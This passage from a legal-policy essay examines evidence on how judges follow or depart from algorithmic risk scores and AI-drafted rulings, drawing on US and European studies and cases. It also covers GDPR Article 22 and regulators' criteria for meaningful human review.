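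The scores influenced sentences, but judges still rejected most recommendations for diversion. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) found that 42% of eligible low-risk offenders received an alternative sentence in 2016. The rate varied widely across judges and court circuits.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after Virginia introduced the scores. For non-violent offenders, overall imprisonment did not change. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

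One reason judges departed from the tool's recommendations was the defendant's age. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gives them higher scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. Using the tool made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up relative to older ones. Had judges followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. This is probably the best field evidence that judges take account of other factors, because they deliberately gave weight to something that a prediction of reoffending doesn't measure. In the published version of their article, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) concluded that strict adherence would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

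Other departures had less to do with the defendant. In Garrett and Monahan's survey of Virginia judges, a strong majority agreed that sentencing eligible offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account. A strong majority also lacked adequate alternatives to prison in their area. A judge who rejects a recommendation for diversion because the county has no treatment programme is considering a factor other than the score, but that factor is the same for every defendant in the county.

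A sizeable minority of the judges disliked the tool. One reported paying "very little attention" to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." This judge's sentences fall outside the restriction on solely automated decisions, but they don't fit the fourth premise well, because the judge hardly reviews the score. Virginia had given judges almost no training in risk assessment. The Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) cites a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with their tool, while 22% were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with it. These judges had the authority that the Working Party requires of a reviewer, but some may have lacked the competence it also requires.

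### Kentucky: a recommendation without new information

Kentucky offers a way to separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that the state's tool added up points from twelve questions. A pending case, for example, counted for 7 points and a prior felony conviction for 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges were told the category but not the total.

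In early 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of these defendants without money bail. In June, a new law kept the risk calculation the same but recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared decisions before and after the law, both for whole risk groups and for people close to the boundary between 13 and 14 points. After the law, lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases. Part of this increase might have come from judges starting to use the risk category, because the law also required them to consider it and some had apparently ignored it before. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the category in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases,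 Albright attributed a 30–40% rise in lenient decisions for borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

A further check used people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. The label "low risk" could hardly have given a judge any new information about them, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed who would take the blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. A judge can also want this protection when a tool recommends detention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions soon returned to normal, and pretrial misconduct hardly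 changed. Most European judges do not face elections, but they face public criticism when someone they release commits a serious crime.

These findings weaken the argument's third premise, which treats the score as a recommendation that the judge assesses on its merits. If Albright is right, a recommendation can also change the outcome because following it is safer for the judge, even if the judge has conscientiously considered every other factor.

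Kentucky's judges kept departing from the recommendations. The law allowed this if they gave a reason, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, a post from the *Kentucky Law Journal*. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) reported that the median judge overruled the presumption of release without money bail about two thirds of the time. Having to give a reason evidently didn't discourage judges much. The Intercept (2020) reported that the law's early effect had faded by 2016.

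### Judges depart more readily from lenient recommendations

In most of these places, judges departed mainly to be stricter than the tool.

| Place | Departures from lenient recommendations | Departures from harsh recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, trial cases with the tool | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, trial cases with the tool | About 72% | About 16% |
| Virginia, non-violent offenders, 2016 | 58% | Not measured |
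| Kentucky, median judge | About two thirds | No harsh recommendations |

McKay's account of bail suggests that judges face pressure to be severe whatever the tool recommends. If they release someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if they detain someone who would have behaved well, nobody finds out. Dane County shows that judges do not always yield to this pressure.

Departures from harsh recommendations matter much more to the legal argument than departures from lenient ones. A person detained despite a low score has no reason to complain that a computer made the decision. The restriction is most useful to someone with a high score, and we can learn little about how judges treat that person from cases where they reject lenient recommendations. In Utah, where judges saw only paperwork, those who also saw the tool's output released about 16% of the people it did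 not recommend for release. Judges who had not seen the output released about 15%, so most of these people would probably have faced the same order without the tool.

### Are judges right to depart?

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had long received a risk score and a recommendation. The judges often overrode the recommendation for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

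The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm would release the 70 with the lowest scores. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 than the judge's 70 would miss court or be rearrested, the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate. The judge detained some of the algorithm's 70, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. But the court assigned judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

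On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges overrode it no more accurately than chance.

All these judges considered factors besides the score, and the skilled ones differed from the rest mainly in which factors they considered. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and what a defendant could afford, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

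Each of these considerations is an "other factor" in the Working Party's example. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant because of an unrelated case the day before has had a real influence on the outcome, so even on the strict reading the order isn't based solely on automated processing. Article 22 therefore doesn't prohibit the decision, though other rules may, particularly if race played a part.

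These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the tool. This is partly because the two teams made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's actual recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions and so produced more unnecessary cash bail. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm's release rate to match the judge's and tested only whether it chose the right people to release. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still recommend detaining too many of them. The studies also looked at different tools in different places.

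Accuracy here means predicting misconduct. That standard is reasonable in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where bail judges must by law consider only factors relevant to that risk. It would be the wrong standard for a Virginia judge who is lenient with a nineteen-year-old because of his age. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier researchers overestimated judges' errors by counting such choices as mistakes.

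Frequent departures from recommendations can create a legal problem. Garrett and Monahan describe litigation over bail in Harris County, Texas, where a federal judge found that local judges rejected recommendations for release up to 66% of the time. The appeal court agreed that the county's bail system violated due process, because individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. A government that cites frequent departures as proof of human judgement may therefore also be providing evidence that its judges' decisions are arbitrary.

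### People with the same score, treated differently

People with the same record get the same score, but judges can still respond to that score differently. In the 2024 version of the Kentucky paper, Albright analysed about 142,000 bail decisions by race. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants in the low- and moderate-risk groups received lenient bail at similar rates. The new recommendation raised that rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. The gap also appeared between defendants with identical scores.

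Most of the statewide racial gap came from differences between judges. Judges with more Black defendants in their courts responded less to the recommendation. When Albright compared defendants who had appeared before the same judge, the gap shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. A judge could therefore have treated every defendant consistently and still contributed to the statewide gap.

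In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the score increased racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths. But disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

A European defendant would struggle to challenge this second kind of inequality under Article 11(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive, which bans profiling that results in discrimination. If two people have the same score and a judge is lenient to only one of them, the state can reply that the profiling treated them equally. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply, but the defendant would need to know how judges had treated other people with that score.

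### European practice and laboratory experiments

There is much less European evidence on how officials use risk scores. The best-known example is RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend or break the conditions of temporary release. Staff answer questions about the prisoner, and the tool calculates a risk level, which staff may change. According to Spanish press reports from 2021, they changed it in only about 3% of assessments.

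The 3% figure is far below the American departure rates, but the two are not directly comparable. Bail judges receive a score that someone else has produced, whereas RisCanvi's users answer its questions themselves, and some of the answers require professional judgement. A psychologist who considers a prisoner dangerous may already have answered accordingly and have little reason to change the result. The figure also covers prison staff, not judges. The judges who supervise sentences in Spain may learn of the risk level through the prison's reports, and they could give it more or less weight than staff do.

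Laboratory experiments help explain how a number can influence a judge who is trying to be independent. In a study published in 2006 by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German legal professionals read about a fictional shoplifter and rolled a pair of dice before choosing a sentence. The researchers had loaded the dice to total three or nine. Participants who rolled three chose sentences averaging about five months, and those who rolled nine chose sentences averaging nearly eight.

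This effect is called anchoring, in which people adjust their estimate from a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. It differs from automation bias because the person need not trust the source of the number. The participants knew that dice contain no information about shoplifters. A judge could consider a risk score unreliable, read the entire file and still choose a higher sentence than they would have without seeing the score. The experiment used a fictional case, with no defendant in the room and no appeal, so it can't show how large the effect would be in court. But it gives a reason to doubt a judge's statement that the score made no difference, even if the judge is sincere.

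The evidence for automation bias among officials is more mixed. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people followed advice more readily from an algorithm than from a human expert. They found no such tendency in any of the experiments, including the third, in which the participants were civil servants. In the second, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits and may have been unusually careful. Selective following could be harder to detect than automation bias, because an official who accepts only the scores that confirm a prejudice will still depart from a fair number of scores.

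*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), an analysis of earlier experiments, found that across many tasks people working with an AI system tend to do better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that this may be partly due to the design of the experiments, because participants often aren't shown the correct answers and so can't learn when to trust the advice. Judges have more experience than participants in a short experiment, but their feedback is one-sided. They may hear that a defendant they released committed a robbery, but they cannot learn how the defendants they detained would have behaved.

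### Does human oversight justify using the tool?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, including the GDPR, that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. In Green's view, most of the research on how people use algorithms suggests that they cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Green argues that the policies make matters worse by giving governments false confidence in tools they should not be using, and that when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who had the final say.

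Applied to the argument about judges, this criticism concerns the purpose of Article 22 rather than its interpretation. A court may be right that a judge's involvement takes a detention order outside the article's restriction. But if the judge doesn't catch the tool's errors, the ruling removes a safeguard without an effective replacement.

The field studies support only part of Green's first claim. They provide little evidence that judges defer to scores automatically, and the judge in Dane County made fewer mistakes than the tool would have made alone. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, a tenth of the judges improved on the algorithm. Oversight can therefore work, but a law that requires "a human" does not guarantee that the human will be one of the better judges. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges to concentrate on the factors the best judges use.

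There are also reasons besides accuracy to involve a judge. A judge who predicts no better than a tool can still hear an objection, explain the order and take responsibility for it. This is a good argument against replacing judges with the tool, but Green does not propose that. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about blame, because a judge who has never seen the tool's weights can't properly answer for them.

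Green would move the main check to before a tool is adopted. An agency would have to justify the tool in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the tool improves people's decisions. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Dane County produced unusually good evidence of this kind, though only after it had begun using the tool. Its officers decided no more accurately with the score than without it, so under Green's test the county would have no reason to keep showing them the score.

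## Does the argument still work when the output is a summary or a draft judgment?

The argument assumes that the judge gets a score from the tool and everything else from other sources. A language model, a program such as ChatGPT that generates text in response to a written request, can summarise the police file, propose reasons for detention or draft the whole order. A judge who signs that order may have considered many factors, all of them selected by the model. The argument is strongest when the judge decides first and uses the model only for the wording.

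### How a summary and a draft strain the argument

Suppose a defendant missed a hearing last year, and page 140 of a 200-page file contains a letter showing that he was in hospital that day. A judge who has a risk score and the file can find the letter and disregard the missed hearing. The letter is an "other factor", as in the Working Party's example, because it did not come from the tool.

Now suppose a language model condenses the file to two pages and leaves out the letter. The judge reads both pages carefully and weighs the missed hearing against the defendant's steady job. These factors all came from the same output, so none of them is "other" in relation to it, and premise 4 only seems true because there are several. The judge can't weigh the letter and has no reason to suspect it exists. The judge could still check the file, but the summary is meant to save them from having to read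 it.

A draft order raises a further problem because it takes less work to accept than to reject. A score of "high" contains neither an order nor reasons, so the judge has to supply both whether or not they agree with it. A draft already contains both, so the judge can simply sign it, and has to write a new judgment only if they reject it.

If a judge edits a model's draft and the court keeps only the final version, nobody can later tell what the model proposed. Researchers could count departures in Dane County because the tool's recommendation and the officer's order were separate records. The written reasons also become less informative. Specific reasons normally suggest that a judge thought about the case, but a language model can produce equally specific reasons for detention and for release.

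A live hearing reduces these problems, because the defence lawyer can tell the judge about the hospital letter directly. The problems are worst in written procedures such as Utah's first bail decisions, where a summary could be almost all the judge sees.

Narrower uses of generative AI cause less difficulty. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an American case in which the majority and the dissent relied on competing ChatGPT queries about whether the danger of a hot car is common knowledge. The judges disclosed the queries and still disagreed, so the answers were much like any other complementary input.

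### The Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT

In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court had to decide whether a judge or a program had made a ruling. The case concerned a boy with autism whose mother wanted his health insurer to waive fees and pay for transport to his therapy. A municipal judge ruled largely in her favour. On 30 January 2023 an appeal judge confirmed the ruling and included in his judgment four questions he had put to ChatGPT 3.5 and its answers. They included whether an autistic minor is exempt from fees for therapy and whether courts should grant such claims.

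The Constitutional Court held that the appeal judgment was valid because the judge had made his decision before he consulted ChatGPT. In the judgment, he stated his position, cited the constitutional provisions, identified a precedent with very similar facts and concluded that the fees were a barrier to treatment before saying that he would use AI to extend his arguments. He also testified under oath that the decision was his own.

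The order of the paragraphs is weak evidence of the order in which the judge reasoned, since he could have consulted ChatGPT before writing the judgment and put its answers at the end. The precedent is better evidence, because it supported the result independently of those answers.

The Corte Constitucional still found that the judge had used ChatGPT improperly. Publishing the questions and answers was not transparent enough, because ChatGPT's answers also depend on context, such as whether the user claims to be a judge or a student. ChatGPT had given the wrong statute as the source of the exemption, and the judge had copied the mistake into the judgment and described the information as verified.

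For future cases, the court allowed judges to use AI for administration and for correcting and summarising texts. They may not use it to interpret facts or evidence, give reasons or reach the decision, and they should not ask a general-purpose model how to resolve a case. These rules are more specific than the word "solely", but they don't make clear whether judges may use AI to summarise evidence. If two witnesses contradict each other, an AI summary of their statements will include some details and omit others, which is close to interpreting the evidence.

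### Two withdrawn American orders

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI-generated errors. Senator Charles Grassley asked them to explain, and they replied that October in letters to the head of the federal courts' administrative office.

Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT, without permission or disclosure, for research in a securities case. Neals's chambers already banned generative AI for research and drafting, but he had told staff of the ban only orally. He issued the opinion on 30 June, and defence lawyers pointed out its mistakes on 22 July.

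Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to synthesise public information from the case record. The resulting order of 20 July temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. Wingate replaced it three days later, after the state's lawyers asked for a correction.

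Both judges explained that an early draft of their own had gone onto the public record by mistake, before their usual review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". Neals has since put his ban in writing, and Wingate now requires a second clerk to check every draft before it reaches him, with a printed copy of each cited case attached.

The judges concede in these explanations that the normal review did not take place, so their authority to change the orders would not satisfy the Working Party. The judges may still have settled the outcome beforehand and left the wording to their staff, in which case neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity chose it. Wingate wrote that the errors did not affect the core legal reasoning or the result.

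In both cases the parties' lawyers raised the errors. Lawyers can look up a citation but would have much more trouble detecting a bad summary. If the judgment never mentions the hospital letter, the defence can't tell whether the judge rejected it or never saw it.

### When does AI use make a ruling invalid?

Courts in 2026 gave different answers. The Supreme Court of India gave the strictest in *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026). An insolvency tribunal had relied on six precedents. Three of the citations led to no such case, and the paragraphs attributed to the other three do not appear in the judgments. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors. The bank told the Supreme Court that its lawyers had not supplied the precedents and that the insolvency tribunal had found them through its own research.

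The Supreme Court set aside both rulings without considering whether the result was right. It held that a ruling based on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the invented material had only an indirect bearing on it.

In the South African case *FJL v TGO*, Wright (2026) left the question of AI open. An acting judge had ordered that two children stay at their private school while their father sought permission to appeal. That judgment contained 11 wrong citations or quotations, including a case that does not exist. Wright and a second judge upheld the order because they thought it was correct. The third judge, Ingrid Opperman, agreed with the result but wrote separately about AI. She made no finding that the acting judge had used it. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the father had been denied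 his constitutional right to a hearing before a court.

The Indian test is much easier to apply, because anyone can check whether a precedent exists. But it would allow a flawless draft that the judge signed unread, and it would invalidate a carefully considered ruling if a clerk had added one invented case. Opperman's test rightly depends on who made the decision, but a litigant will rarely be able to prove who did.

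Invented authorities in a decision show that nobody checked the citations, but they are weaker evidence of who chose the outcome. *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) mentions reports that the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award because his use of AI, evident from invented authorities, amounted to delegating the decision.

### What court policies allow

Quebec's courts adopted joint guidelines after the press reported that a judge's decision cited fake cases. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision Against You?* (Lee, 2026) reports that judges there may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in specified sources. They may not use it to analyse facts, assess evidence, determine the outcome or draft reasons.

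The US federal courts are more permissive. Their interim guidance of July 2025, which Neals quotes, is meant to allow "use of and experimentation with AI tools", but judges may set stricter rules. Neals also notes that ordinary research tools now have AI built in, which makes a complete ban hard to define.

The Netherlands has gone further towards official use of AI in drafting. The Dutch judiciary's strategy, *Verantwoord en innovatief* (de Rechtspraak, 2025), presents AI as a possible answer to the shortage of judges and to long delays. According to *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter op weg naar verantwoord gebruik*, an article on civil judges, the strategy identifies opportunities for AI in drafting and summarising rulings and in analysing large files. *Generatieve AI als onderzoekstool binnen de rechtspraak*, a presentation by van den Hurk and Klaar (2026), lists analysing a criminal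 file as a possible use.

The Rotterdam district court has tried using AI to help write the part of a criminal judgment that explains the sentence. Advocatie, a Dutch legal news site, reports that the model helped structure and phrase the explanation, and that judges and a court lawyer checked its suggestions and changed them where necessary. The judges stressed that AI made no decisions.

Quebec would not allow the Rotterdam trial, because judges there may not use AI to draft their reasons, even after they have decided. The Dutch approach fits the complementary-input argument well if the judges really have decided the sentence beforehand. The case for Quebec's stricter rule is that writing reasons can change a decision. A judge who struggles to justify a four-year sentence may realise that it should be two years, and a model that supplies the justification removes that check.

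Private arbitration offers a possible remedy for bad summaries. Milo describes a tool that the American Arbitration Association introduced in November 2025 for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The tool summarises each side's submissions and, only after the parties have checked the summary, drafts an award for a human arbitrator to revise. In a criminal court, the defence could use such a check to restore the hospital letter to the summary before the judge read anything.

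### Judges have long signed drafts by clerks

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that judges have always signed text that other people wrote. In 1999 Milo assisted an arbitrator, Peter Reynolds, and wrote the first draft of an award based on Reynolds's views and directions. Reynolds then revised it substantially. The losing company found out from the bill and claimed that Reynolds had delegated his decision. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award, partly because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work. The test was whether the arbitrator had "exercised his own judgment".

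This is a good defence of a judge who reaches a view, instructs a model and rewrites its draft. It does not help a judge who asks a model for the outcome and approves the answer, because the same court said that an assistant may never take over the decision. Even when the judge decides first, a model differs from a clerk in important ways.

A clerk answers to the judge and can be fired for a careless draft. Neals and Wingate both took action over the conduct of the person involved, but nobody can discipline ChatGPT. The judge is responsible either way, though that responsibility has limits. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* reports on *Phillips v. Parlade*, in which a litigant sued a Nevada judge for allegedly leaving a ruling entirely to AI. In August 2026 a federal court held that the judge was immune from the claim, without deciding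 whether she had used AI. Immunity would presumably also protect a judge who signed a clerk's draft unread, so the difference between clerks and models is modest on this point.

A draft is harder to check when a model wrote it than when a clerk did. A judge can ask a clerk why the draft omits a hospital letter, and the clerk can say whether they saw it. A model will also produce an answer, but the answer may not reflect how it generated the draft. However, a model can attach a page reference to every sentence, which makes its statements easier to verify but doesn't help the judge find what it left out.

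A clerk's draft is not necessarily more legally accurate than a language model's. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a language model cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. It was formalistic, much like the law students in those experiments. If experienced judges contribute something besides legal accuracy, a model's draft may lack it, and the judge has to notice what is missing.

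The comparison with a clerk's draft fails because a model can produce more drafts than a judge has time to check. A clerk may need days to write a draft, so a judge with two clerks receives only a few each week and can read the files behind them. A model can produce forty drafts in a morning, and reading those forty files would take twenty hours at half an hour each. A judge who approves all the drafts the same day hasn't read all the files, and automation bias makes the judge less likely to notice what is missing. When a court adopts drafting tools because it is short of judges, the time its judges spend checking drafts reduces the time the tools save.

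Different clerks also make different mistakes. If a whole court uses one model that tends to leave out medical letters, that omission could affect every defendant who has such a letter.

### Does Article 22 apply to a draft?

The Court of Justice has not ruled on a draft judgment, so the answer must come from the wording of Article 22 and from SCHUFA. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not cover a ruling like the Indian one on a company's insolvency. The article can apply to a decision that involves no profiling. If a judge signs an eviction order drafted by a model without meaningfully reviewing it, the order is solely automated, even if the model only rearranged the landlord's documents.

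In SCHUFA, the Court treated the credit score as a decision in itself, but its reasoning concerned profiling. A draft judgment can therefore probably count as a decision only if it evaluates the person.

| What the model produces | Does it evaluate the person? | What could be a solely automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A translation, or a list of documents by date | No | The order, if the judge's review is nominal |
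| A summary of the evidence on whether the defendant will flee | Probably | The order, and also the summary if the judge draws strongly on it |
| A draft finding that the defendant is likely to reoffend | Yes | The order, and also the draft if the judge draws strongly on it |
| Reasons drafted from the judge's own findings | No, the judge did | Neither, if the judge really decided first |

The request matters as much as the output. A request to list the missed hearings calls for text processing, while a request to say how reliable the defendant is calls for an evaluation, even if both answers fill one paragraph. A list can still mislead the judge by omitting a hospital letter that explains an absence. Article 22 would then give the defendant little protection if the judge had reviewed the list in good faith, although the rule that personal data must be accurate might help.

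If a draft counts as a decision, a judiciary's own strategy or guidelines would hardly be enough to authorise it, since Austria's Supreme Administrative Court found that even a statutory power to assess jobseekers was not enough. The defendant would also find it harder to complain about a draft than about a prison service's risk score, because drafting a ruling is almost certainly judicial work, which data protection authorities are not allowed to supervise.

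Courts can also fall outside Article 22 by taking the sensible precaution of not entering personal data. The Colombian judge entered no data about the boy, and Advocatie reports that the Rotterdam court entered no privacy-sensitive information. A general question, such as whether autistic minors are exempt from fees, may involve no personal data, so data protection law would not apply to the model's answer, even if that answer determined the ruling. Removing a defendant's name from a summary of his crime probably doesn't have the same effect, because the court still knows whose case it is.

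Rules that reserve particular tasks for the judge suit language models better. Under Italy's Article 15, the defence can argue that the model assessed the evidence, whether or not it processed personal data or profiled anyone. Colombia's ban on using AI to interpret facts and evidence works similarly. Both would cover a summary that resolves a conflict between two witnesses, even if the judge then considered the sentence carefully.

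## How can real review be told from nominal review?

A judge's order can look the same whether the judge weighed the whole file or just adopted the score. To tell the difference, data protection authorities look at the conditions of the review, such as whether the reviewer had enough time and was free to disagree. Good conditions make real review possible but don't prove that it happened. To prove that, a court needs to know what judges would have decided without the score, which usually takes data on hundreds of cases. A single defendant has only the file, the timing and the judge's written reasons as evidence.

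### What regulators would ask

In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, gives the most usable list of what a reviewer needs: the authority to change the outcome, the training to evaluate it, the independence to dispute it and the means to do all this, including information and time. The AEPD illustrates authority with a prisoner who applies for parole. A judge decides on the application, and a report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction that he will reoffend. A prison officer who can change neither the prediction nor the decision lacks authority, so the claim that a human was involved depends on the judge, however many officers handle the report.

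The Dutch authority's guidance covers both Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025), so it is relevant to criminal courts too. The authority consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March 2025 and published the final version in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version has the same four parts as the draft, on people, technology, process and governance. The detailed questions discussed here come from the draft.

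The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, disclaims any legal interpretation in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) is a self-assessment tool, not a compliance test.

None of these documents binds a judge, but a defence lawyer, court administrator or appeal court can ask the same questions of a court that uses scores.

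| Subject | Question | Where to look for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can the judge depart from the score without extra work or unwelcome consequences? | Court procedures, past departures |
| Competence | Could the judge decide without the tool, and does the judge know how often it is wrong? | Training records, the hearing |
| Information | Did the judge have the tool's inputs, and facts the tool lacked? | The file, the score report |
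| Time | How many cases and pages did the judge have to get through? | The day's list, hearing times |
| Order | Did the judge see the score before reading the file? | System logs, court procedures |
| Reasons | Did the judge explain why the score deserved to be followed? | The order, the hearing record |

Judges have formal authority to depart from a score, so a test of real review should examine what happens when they do. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes a Polish employment service whose handbook stated that the system recorded every change staff made. Because they feared punishment for mistakes, staff rarely departed from the algorithm's result. Requiring judges to explain their decisions in writing only when they depart from the score would also make agreement the easier choice. The Dutch draft avoids this by expecting reviewers to justify accepting a result as well as rejecting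 it, whereas the EDPS mentions an explanation only for rejection. The Dutch approach suits courts better because defendants need an explanation most when a judge detains them in line with a high score.

The EDPS gives a rare European example that concerns judges' competence. Courts in the Basque Country use EPV-R, a tool originally developed for the police, to assess the risk of severe violence against a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results, and some followed its recommendations uncritically. A lawyer can test competence at the hearing by asking what a "high" rating means, how many people with that rating go on to offend, and which change in the defendant's circumstances would lower it.

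The authorities disagree somewhat about how much information a reviewer should have. The AEPD wants the reviewer to be able to learn everything that shaped the result, including how the data was collected and which circumstances the model ignored. The Dutch authority warns that too much data can overwhelm people. Respondents to its consultation described some algorithms as virtually impossible to follow, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making*. The EDPS warns that explanations can do harm. In an experiment it cites, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressant treatments for fictional patients were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. A short list of "main factors" printed under a high score could mislead a judge in the same way. Facts about the defendant that the tool never processed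 are probably more useful to a judge than a simple explanation of how the tool works.

The time available for review is easier to check. The AEPD gives the example of someone who must review 100 reports of 100 pages every day, or about 21 pages a minute. A judge with forty files of 50 pages and a four-hour morning would have to read more than eight pages a minute, even with no time spent on hearings. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time because the right amount depends on the decision, while the EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift. For a defence lawyer, the court's list of cases for the day may be the best available evidence of nominal review. A short list does not prove that review was real, though, since a judge with enough time may still not read the file.

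The Dutch authority discusses the order in which a reviewer sees the material, because a score that the judge sees first can act as an anchor. The EDPS suggests that auditors consider whether reviewers should form their own view before the system reveals its result. The AEPD does not discuss the order.

The EDPS also defines meaningful oversight more strictly than the Working Party did. It requires involvement that "improves the quality of the decisions", whereas the Working Party asked whether the human influenced the result. Most of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied would meet the Working Party's standard but fail the EDPS's, because their departures from the algorithm made predictions worse. Influence is the better test for Article 22, which does not mention the quality of decisions. The EDPS's definition is more useful to a court administrator deciding whether to buy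 a tool.

The EDPS thinks that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated on its own. It calls this a "presumption of automation by default". The EDPS's report disclaims legal interpretation, so a lawyer should read the presumption as advice on designing safeguards that does not reverse the burden of proof.

Regulators also differ on how many people should review a decision and how many decisions they should review. Under the EDPS checklist, more than one person independently oversees decisions with legal effects, so a detention hearing before a single judge would not meet it. The AEPD suggests more than one person only in some cases. For systems that make very large numbers of decisions, the EDPS accepts that humans may check a sample, though it warns that the harm may already have happened. Draft guidance from the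 UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), is stricter. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms*, someone must review every decision while it can still change, and occasional spot checks are not enough. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

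### What the Court of Justice required for air passengers

The CJEU set binding rules on human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the judgment on air passengers' data that Biltgen discussed. A unit in each member state automatically compares booking data with databases and preset criteria, and an officer reviews each match before the unit passes it to the police or another authority.

The Court held that the officer must look for false matches and discriminatory results, and must not pass on a match that gives no reasonable grounds to suspect terrorism or serious crime. Member states must ensure that the unit sets clear and objective criteria for the review, so that officers apply the same standard.

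The judgment also rules out machine learning that can change its own criteria or their weights without human intervention. The Court said that such systems might make the officer's review redundant, because it could be impossible to understand why the program had produced a match.

This exclusion rests on the word "pre-determined" in the passenger data directive, which neither Article 11 nor Article 22 contains, and many risk scores use fixed weights anyway. But the Court's reason applies equally to a judge who receives a score with secret weights, because the judge can set other evidence against the score but can't check whether it is right.

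The requirement of objective criteria is harder to apply to judges than to border officers, because a ministry can instruct only the officers. Parliament can still write criteria for detention into a statute, and appeal courts can develop them in case law, so judges can have a common standard.

Nominal review is also easier to detect in passenger screening than in court. Most matches were false, so an officer who confirmed nearly all of them would clearly not be reviewing them. There is no comparable figure for how often a careful judge should agree with a risk score.

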